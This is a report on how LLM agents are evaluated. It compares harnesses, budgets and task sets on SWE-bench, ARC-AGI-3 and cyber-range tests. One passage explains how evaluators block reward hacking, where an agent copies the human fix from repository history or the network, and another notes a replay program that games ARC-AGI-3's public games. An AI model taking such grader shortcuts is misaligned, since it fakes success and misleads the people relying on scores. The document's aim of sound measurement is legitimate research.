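# Standard protocols for evaluating LLM agents, and how much evaluation practice differs

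## What an agent evaluation consists of, and what a standard would have to fix

An LLM agent is a large language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It can run commands, edit files or browse websites, read the result of each action, and choose the next one. Companies, independent testers and government institutes evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Most of these tests measure what an agent can do, such as repairing a faulty program. Others measure conduct, meaning what an agent tends to do, such as whether it cheats or exceeds its permissions. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method.

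As of December 2026, several shared tools and guidance documents for agent evaluation exist, and many organisations use some of them, but no single protocol covers the whole field. Two organisations can publish scores under the same benchmark name after running rather different tests. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) singles out two recent frameworks, Harbor and Exgentic, for offering one protocol across many benchmarks, but describes even these as first steps.

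### One run, from task description to score

The parts of a test are easiest to see in a single run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each began as an "issue", a public report of a fault or request for a change, which the project's programmers later resolved. In one issue, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, found that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes this issue as an example of a well-made task.

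The runner is the software that launches tasks, starts the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. The environment is the computer, website or simulated world in which the agent acts. For the SymPy task, the runner first sets up the environment as a Docker container, an isolated Linux system, with a copy of SymPy from before the repair.

The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, provides tools, keeps memory, retries after errors and determines when to stop. It then sends the model a prompt containing the text of the issue and a list of tools. The model might respond with a request to search the code for "kernS". The harness runs the search in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. In the same way, the model can open a file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and try again. The step-by-step record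 of all this is the trajectory.

The loop ends when the model submits its repair or the run exhausts its budget, which is the set of limits on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps, time, money and attempts. Long runs are expensive because the harness sends the growing conversation again at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens, the model reads about *cn*²/2 tokens in total over *n* steps. A long run can also outgrow the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once. Some harnesses then use compaction, which means summarising earlier parts of the run to keep the important information.

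The last component is the grader, which can be tests, rules or a second model, and which determines whether the run succeeded. OpenAI describes two sets of tests for each SWE-bench task, both hidden from the agent. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. For the SymPy task, it includes a check that kernS handles the expression that used to crash it. The second set passes both before and after the human repair, and checks that the agent's change hasn't broken the rest of the program. The agent solves a task only if both sets pass, and its benchmark score is the share of tasks it solves.

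Other kinds of task need other graders. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The guide uses "evaluation harness" for what this report calls the runner, and "agent harness" or "scaffold" for what this report calls the harness, so "harness" alone can mean either program. Anthropic states clearly that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

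### Why a test of many steps has more moving parts

When each test item is a single question with a single answer, the tester has few decisions to make. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, supplies each question and four possible answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, the tester chooses only the instructions around the question and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Epoch AI compared four public implementations and found that each worded the instructions differently, with default temperatures ranging from 0.0 to 1.0. When it varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with so few questions.

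Scores for older models were sometimes harder to reproduce. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 65% in the model's launch results. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify the exact cause, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

An agent test involves those two choices plus the tools, the rest of the harness, the environment and a much larger budget. An agent's steps also depend on one another, unlike answers to separate GPQA questions. A mistake changes the files the agent will read later, and everything it writes becomes part of the input for its next step.

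Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early runs of the same task diverge. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten attempts at every task in each combination. They then found the first token that differed between pairs of trajectories for the same task. For DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, in the simpler harness at its usual temperature, the median pair first differed at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, only delayed this to the 56th token, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences.

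Even at temperature zero, two runs of the same model in the same harness can end differently. In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked to change Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a "Paginator". The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

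Many such accidents cancel out across 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's overall score varied between repetitions over a range of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A difference in setup, however, can push every run in the same direction, so repetition will not average it away. Both harnesses in the study kept the full conversation, so its figures exclude any variation from compaction.

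### SWE-bench Verified as different parties have run it

SWE-bench Verified shows such differences well because everyone starts from the same 500 tasks and several parties have described their setups in some detail. OpenAI and the creators of the original SWE-bench released it in August 2024, after 93 software developers helped screen out unclear tasks and unfair tests. It has since lost some of its standing, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

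The most visible difference is how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified each company uses. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 in August 2025 because solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Epoch AI uses 484, and its *SWE-bench Verified* gives similar reasons for excluding the other 16, such as tests that need network access or software versions that clash. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by May 2025 it was reporting on all 500, in *Introducing Claude 4*.

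These omissions matter little when comparing scores. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's published results without the 16 tasks it excludes, the score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that failed all 16 and solved everything else. Epoch AI considers anything near that unlikely because agents had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 on 500. If o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks, its score would have risen only to about 70.5%, so the missing tasks cannot explain why it scored lower than Claude Opus 4. Differences in prompts, tools and budgets might explain it.

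Epoch AI's current setup illustrates how many such decisions there are. Its prompt contains the issue, information about the project's code repository, the available tools and the token budget. It also tells the model not to change the tests. Otherwise, a model might reasonably rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail because the grader uses the original tests. The harness is a simple loop: the model takes one action, then receives the output and a reminder of its remaining budget. The model can use a command line, a text editor in the style of Anthropic's, and a patch tool in the style of OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose the two editing tools because they belong to the two leading providers of coding models and other developers often adopt them.

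The budget is 2 million tokens of ordinary reading and writing, including the model's reasoning, plus 20 million tokens of "cached" reading, where the provider reuses text it has already processed. A model that passes either limit must submit whatever it has. Epoch AI reports that models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. For an earlier model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic instead let the run continue until the model stopped on its own or exceeded its 200,000-token context.

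Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the part of the repository's history that came after the issue, because an agent could use either to find the human programmers' repair and copy it. Copying the repair would be reward hacking, which means getting credit from the grader by a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. A tester who left the later history in place could report a higher score for the same agent, and readers could not tell this from the score alone.

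Other evaluators have made different choices. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and said the same prompt did not help o3. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models a command line and a file editor, but not the planning tool it had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a separate comparison in which every model gets only a command line, inside a small harness called mini-SWE-agent. They caution that results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable, because version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and version 2 uses the tool-calling interface.

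These choices can change scores substantially. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and removed results from the old setup from its default chart. Epoch AI does not report how much scores rose, and because it changed all three at once, we cannot tell from the upgrade how much each contributed.

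Brand and Denain (2025) had already reported weaknesses in the older setup in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found that some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools at all, which ended the run in failure, and that one DeepSeek model scored 33% with that setup, against the 57.6% its developer reported with another harness. Such a low score reflects the fit between model and tools more than skill at repairing software.

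Anthropic's results show how a larger budget and an added selection step can raise a score. In a "high compute" run of SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic let the model make several attempts at each task, discarded repairs that broke the repository's visible tests, and had a scoring model pick the best of the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% on the same 500 tasks. Both scores are valid, but only the lower one measures how often the model succeeds with a single attempt at each task.

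### From separate benchmarks to common tools

Part of this variety is historical. The first prominent agent benchmarks appeared in 2023, and each came with its own agents and code. AgentBench covered operating systems, databases, games and household tasks, WebArena provided working copies of websites, and SWE-bench drew on real software repositories. A team that wanted results on all of them had to get several unrelated systems working. Outside developers also wrote better harnesses for the same tasks. OpenAI noted that by August 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

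Shared evaluation tools followed from 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, an open-source runner that Epoch AI now uses for its evaluations. BrowserGym brought several web benchmarks under one interface, and SWE-bench gained a Docker-based runner that made its results easier to reproduce. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard put coding, web and other benchmarks on one platform, although Yehudai and colleagues note that it could not run the same harness in every environment. Harbor and Exgentic are meant to make this possible, and outside evaluators have begun to use them. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran its tests through Harbor, contributed fixes to the framework, and documented its hardware because infrastructure can affect coding results.

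### Four proposals for what to standardise

People who want more uniform practice disagree about which part of an evaluation to standardise. Some favour a shared harness, applied unchanged to every model in a comparison, because it sets the prompts, tools and stopping rules together. The objection is that a harness that suits one model may hold another back, which would hinder elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can credibly give.

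Others would leave the harness open and standardise the task format, so that different runners can use the same packaged task, environment and grader. There is also a case for standardising only the reporting, so that every score comes with its harness, budget, task list and number of runs. Some want governments or standards bodies to set official rules for how testers should proceed.

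## The case for testing every model in the same harness

Many readers of agent scores want to know which of two models is better. If the models ran in different harnesses, the gap between their scores may come from the models, the harnesses or both, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that testers should hold everything except the model fixed.

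Some simple algebra shows why. Let *s*(A, *h*) be the score of model A in harness *h*, and suppose one company publishes *s*(A, *h*₁) while another publishes *s*(B, *h*₂). Then:

*s*(A, *h*₁) − *s*(B, *h*₂) = [*s*(A, *h*₁) − *s*(B, *h*₁)] + [*s*(B, *h*₁) − *s*(B, *h*₂)]

The first bracket compares two models in one harness. The second compares two harnesses using one model, so it doesn't measure whether A is better than B. Running both models in *h*₁ makes the second bracket zero.

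Zhu and colleagues liken using the same harness to using a wind tunnel. Engineers compare two wing shapes by putting both in the same airflow, which needn't resemble a real flight, so that any difference comes from the wings and not from the aircraft or the weather.

Their claim covers only comparisons between models. They expect companies to keep improving the harnesses of products such as the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), and they treat which product works best as a separate question.

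### What a tester would have to hold fixed

Under this proposal, each benchmark keeps its own tasks, tools and environments. The tester standardizes how the harness presents them to the model and acts on its replies, which involves more choices than one might expect.

The prompt is the most obvious difference between harnesses. Zhu and colleagues compare the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, with smolagents, an open-source harness for general use. BFCL's prompt has about 200 words and specifies only the answer format. The smolagents prompt has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. The planning routine can have a separate effect, since some harnesses prompt the model to break a task into parts, review its errors or revise its plan, while others leave these steps to the model.

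A harness's memory policy determines what the model can still read late in a long run. When the context fills up, one harness may drop the oldest messages, while another compacts the context or lets the model retrieve older messages. A model can fail a task because the harness discarded something the model had found earlier.

Tool definitions are hard to keep identical because providers accept different ones. OpenAI rejects some types of input that Google's Gemini software allows, and Gemini rejects some standard keywords in tool definitions. Parsing and retry rules matter most for models that write their tool calls as ordinary text. If a model adds a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the call and the run continues.

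The tester must also hold inference settings constant, such as temperature and the software that serves the model. The provider can matter too, because Microsoft's Azure service may block a prompt that OpenAI's own interface accepts, and the grader will count this as a failure by the model. Every run also needs the same starting environment, which is difficult on the live web because pages change or disappear between tests.

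Zhu and colleagues propose publishing all these choices as a numbered specification and comparing scores only within the same version. They recommend smolagents as the reference harness, but would also allow others that use the same model interface, tool-calling path and memory format. They say the scores would remain directly comparable. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because two harnesses could meet those conditions even if one had a 200-word prompt and the other a 2,000-word prompt.

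### Minimal harnesses for coding tests

Evaluators can limit the harness's influence by using a very small one. The SWE-bench team introduced one, mini-SWE-agent, in July 2025, a year after building SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness with special tools for editing and searching code. By then, according to the project's page, *Mini SWE Agent*, models had improved enough that they no longer needed many of those tools.

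The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, although *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the full program at about 9,000. The model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. Each command runs as a separate process, so changing directory in one command does not affect the next. The harness adds every command and its output to the conversation and never shortens or rearranges it, so the trajectory is exactly what the model read.

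Strong models do well in the minimal harness. It reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% with it. However, these results don't show whether the harness suits all models equally well.

SWE-bench's full leaderboard accepts any kind of system, including ones that make several attempts and review the results. The SWE-bench team had originally wanted to evaluate the models themselves, so it added a bash-only leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent for every model. This leaderboard is now the default view of SWE-bench Verified on the benchmark's front page. Each result lists the harness version. The team fixes faults and clarifies the prompt, but does not tune the setup to raise scores.

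Even here, "the same settings" is ambiguous. In version 1, the team set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. In version 2, the team leaves the temperature unset, so each model runs at its provider's default.

Other testers have adopted the harness or copied its settings. EvalScope, an open-source runner, copies the SWE-bench configuration, with defaults of 250 steps per task and 60 seconds per command. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific agent model, reports mini-SWE-agent results on two benchmarks. For one of them, SWE-bench Pro, the developers modified the official environment so that agents could not find the solution in the code's history. Their SWE-bench Pro score was therefore produced with the same harness as other published scores, but possibly in a different environment.

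Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, also set out to use one harness. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) produced the original results in *SWE-Bench Pro* by running every model in SWE-agent with its default prompt. Models called tools through their native interface where possible, and the harness extracted calls from the text of open-weight models. They also tried Agentless, another popular harness, but rejected it because it handled changes across several files poorly and produced low scores. The decision was sensible, but it shows that even a shared harness is chosen partly for the scores it produces.

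Scale AI's public SEAL leaderboard no longer uses a single harness. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the top five entries ran in mini-SWE-agent and the other twenty in SWE-agent. Some entries had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SWE-agent, so we can't credit the whole six-point gap to the newer model. Scale AI found that the two harnesses gave comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this may not hold for other models.

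A shared harness also can't fix faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, for instance because the tests require details missing from the instructions. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### One harness for many kinds of task

A command line is enough for most coding tasks, but customer service, web research and games need other tools. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared harness for this wider range of tasks. It has the same lead author as the argument for a unified framework, and puts much of that argument into practice.

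The team converted seven existing benchmarks, covering 24 domains, into a common form made up of instructions, tools and environments. Each tool is a Python function with declared input and output types. Every task starts in its own copy of the environment, so one run cannot alter the next. The model runs at temperature zero in a harness based on smolagents and makes one tool call at a time, for at most 20 steps. For web research, testers can replace the live web with saved pages.

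UniACE keeps each benchmark's criteria for success. If a task involves changing a database, the grader runs the benchmark's reference solution from the same starting point and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. If a task requires both a correct answer and a correct final database, the two scores are multiplied, so the task scores zero if either is wrong.

The study covers 15 models and more than 400,000 runs, but only four of the models ran on nearly all the benchmarks. Their results show why a common harness across benchmarks is useful. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.3% on database tasks but only 35.1% on telecom support, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 85.1%. If each benchmark had used its own harness, the harnesses could have explained part of that contrast.

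Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, instead wrote a new benchmark and its harness together. It has 300 tasks, including office work, video analysis and consultations with a simulated user, and the team used it to compare 14 models. Each run has three phases:

- **Setup.** The runner creates a fresh container and starts any mock services the task needs, such as email or a calendar.
- **Execution.** The agent works with 11 built-in tools, for jobs such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, plus the task's own services.
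- **Judging.** The runner adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read them. The grader then uses the trajectory, the services' own logs and the files the agent left behind.

Each model runs each task three times, at temperature zero and its highest reasoning setting. The harness has no model-specific prompts or retry rules.

Ye and colleagues give two reasons for not testing models inside commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex. These products differ in their tools and retry rules, so a score would partly measure the vendor's engineering. Vendors also change the products between releases, so nobody can reproduce earlier scores.

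Their own harness borrows ideas from Claude Code, among others, so it might favour Claude models. They report two checks for this. First, no model family leads on every measure. GPT-5.4 passed the most multimodal tasks, for example, while Claude models led on office work. Second, the harness rejected 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool calls as invalid and 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.3% for all 14 models together.

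These checks are weak evidence that the harness is neutral. A harness could add several points to every Claude score and still leave another model ahead on some measures. A low rejection rate means a model can follow the tools' format, but the tools might still suit one model's way of working better than another's. Both checks also cover only Claude, so we can't tell from them whether the harness puts another model family at a disadvantage.

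Running the same models in a second harness would be a better test. The team ran a similar check on the simulated user and the grader of the consultations. Claude Opus 4.6 normally fills both roles, so they replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked first among the three models they retested.

### Rankings that depend on the harness

A shared harness removes the second bracket in the equation above, but the first still depends on the harness the tester chose, so model A might beat model B in *h*₁ and lose to it in *h*₂.

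Something like this happened when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran every model on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, to compare them fairly. GPT models scored 4 to 25 points lower there than in OpenAI's own Codex, while Claude models roughly matched or beat Anthropic's reported scores. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore came out ahead of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, although GPT-5.4 was ahead on the companies' own figures. Leaving tools out can lower one model's score more than another's, so even a minimal harness may not be neutral.

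One possible explanation is that companies develop models and products together. Zhu and colleagues note that vendors often fine-tune a model to work well in their own product. The wind tunnel comparison is less helpful here because a model, unlike a wing, may have been trained to work in a particular harness.

In the UniACE results, the most common failure label for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 37.8%, was output that the harness could not parse. For GPT-5-mini, 32.4% of the failure labels were for reaching the step limit. A more lenient parser or a longer limit might have turned some of these failures into successes, and the models would not all have gained equally.

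UniACE's harness also gives the model a lot of help. Its prompt is about 120 lines long and includes an example of answering a question with two searches in a row. In one BFCL task, the agent had to find the current headmistress of the school that a football coach once attended. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "I do not know" after three steps in BFCL's original harness, but found the name in UniACE's after five or eight steps, depending on the form of the search results. The two harnesses differed in several ways, and the team did not test which one made the difference. Zhu and colleagues say that UniACE makes the effects of the harness explicit but doesn't remove them, which seems true of any shared harness.

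A newsletter post from Epoch AI warns that a tester who adjusts the harness to each model may end up optimising for the benchmark itself, and will find it harder to compare the models. The post considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends using leading products to find out what the best agents can do. A tester who wants to rank models could make the ranking more convincing by repeating the test in two or three shared harnesses and reporting whether the order changes.

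### Separate tracks for models and agents

Another objection is that when the harness is locked, a company can't raise its score by designing a better one. Better tools, memory and planning can make an agent more useful without any change to the model.

Zhu and colleagues reply that models and complete agents need separate comparisons. SWE-bench already does this, with a bash-only leaderboard for models and a full leaderboard for complete agents.

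This largely answers the objection about credit, since a better harness can move up the full leaderboard. But it doesn't make the model track neutral, and it assumes that a model can be separated from its harness. If a company has trained a model to use its own product's tools, some of the benefit is in the model itself, but a test that offers only a command line may not show it.

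## The case for testing each model in the setup that suits it best

Companies train models to work with particular tools and kinds of memory, so some evaluators argue that a low score in a shared harness may reflect a poor fit with the harness rather than a lack of ability. They would give each model the tools, prompts, memory and budget with which it performs best.

In the notation of the last section, they want to know *E*(A), the highest value of *s*(A, *h*) over the setups a capable user could reasonably put together. Nobody can try every setup, but *s*(A, *h*) can't exceed *E*(A) for any harness *h* a tester picks, apart from luck, so a test in one harness gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

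A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure, and this matters most for questions of risk. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack without human help. A successful test shows that it could, but if the model fails, someone with a better harness may still succeed with it. If the institute understates the model's ability, a company may release it without the safeguards it needs, whereas overstating the ability leads to delay and unnecessary precautions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" in tests of capability. It also warns that a test of safeguards with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe an attack is.

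### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The best-documented argument about this concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. Each game appears as a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. At each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones, so a player needs to remember what it has learned.

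The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is:

*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A cap on each game's score prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, ranked those who finished a level by their number of actions, and used the upper-median performer as the human baseline.

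Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at any length before each move without losing points, but if it forgets a rule and has to rediscover it by experiment, the extra moves lower its score.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games, keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. Its official leaderboard uses the semi-private games. At launch, every model on it received the same short prompt and no tools, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

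ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model copes with something unfamiliar, not the ingenuity of the people who built its harness. It had hired researchers to write harnesses for three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that gains from handcrafted harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. This example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because neither game is on ARC Prize's list of the three targets, so the harness seems to have helped on one new game and not on the other.

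### The two features OpenAI blamed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. This puzzled the company because the model could finish commercial video games, so it looked through some of the model's attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness.

One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this harness kept only the replies. Suppose the model works out at move 12 that clicking a certain cell rotates a shape. At move 13, its context still includes the click and any brief note from its reply, but not the reasoning that connected the click to the rotation.

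The other was that in long games, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early moves and notes.

OpenAI trains its models with earlier reasoning left in the conversation, and uses compaction when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the interface through which developers use its models, with both features turned on. Together, the two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

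The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's new 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score was an official one, from the semi-private games in the official harness. In that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which shows how much the choice of games matters. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which model is better.

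François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format remain off limits, but general settings that any API user can turn on are acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but would accept this if testers report the settings and the cost clearly. The Decoder took the reply as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

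The Decoder also reported that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older style of API, without features that Anthropic's API already had. If so, the two companies' models ran under different conditions despite using the same harness.

### Two official scores for one model

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own context management, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and cost on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

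| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

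ARC Prize's summary compares Astra's best score in each harness, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but these come from different effort settings. At max effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at max effort. At every setting, the higher-scoring harness also cost less.

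Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, possibly because much of the extra thinking in the Standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The pattern isn't fully consistent, since Astra scored higher with no effort than with low effort. But ARC Prize reports a single run at each setting, so some of this may be chance.

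OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's earlier coverage, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

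That improvement is a good argument for keeping the Standard harness. A model that loses its private reasoning can still do well if it writes useful notes, and Astra had become good at this. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. Writing such notes is a skill, but Astra doesn't need it when its reasoning is preserved, as the 99.9% result shows.

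In response to the dispute, ARC Prize says the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is for finding out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It now reports the two results separately, labels the harness used for each, and describes both setups in its *Official Testing Policy*.

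OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both versions of Astra score at or near the maximum in the adapted setup, so only the standard setup can still show much difference between them.

### What a result on the public games can show

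Other developers have gone further than Chollet's rule would allow. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 with an open-source toolkit for building agents. The harness logged the game to a file. Before choosing its moves, the agent could search that log and write and run its own programs. Strands contrasts its 99.95% with the model's official score of 30.16%.

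The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands mentions 734 scripts "across 25 games", and the public set has 25 games. *Schema* (2026), a paper about another specialised system for these games, explains that only ARC Prize runs the semi-private evaluations. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because it can't rule out that a harness's designers drew on the public games. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

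Nothing suggests that Strands did this. But the 70-point gap combines the effect of the tools with any difference between the two sets of games, and that difference is hard to correct for. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its original paper, but describes them as harder than the semi-private set in its current testing policy.

The tools also change what the score means. An agent that can run code can build a small simulation of the game and search for a good plan there, and none of this counts as an action. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness that the Strands harness draws on, the model wrote board parsers, planners and a maze solver. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That may be what someone wants to know when deciding whether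 an agent could do a job, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model learns new games more efficiently than people do.

### Larger budgets on long tasks

The games are an unusual test, but evaluators have found similar effects on long cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's playbook reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction. Testing without compaction would have understated what the model could do.

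The token budget can matter as much as the harness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which develops the Inspect runner, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a sequence of 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no special skill needed from the operator, and that results were still improving at the highest budget.

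To see why such a score is a lower bound, suppose a tester makes *N* runs and counts a run as successful once the agent has produced a correct answer. The success rate with a budget of *T* tokens is then:

*S*(*T*) = (number of runs that reach a correct answer within *T* tokens) / *N*

Extending the runs can only add successes, so *S*(*T*) never falls as *T* grows. If *S*(*T*) is still rising when the tester stops, some of the unfinished runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that the agent has reached its limit, although only in that harness.

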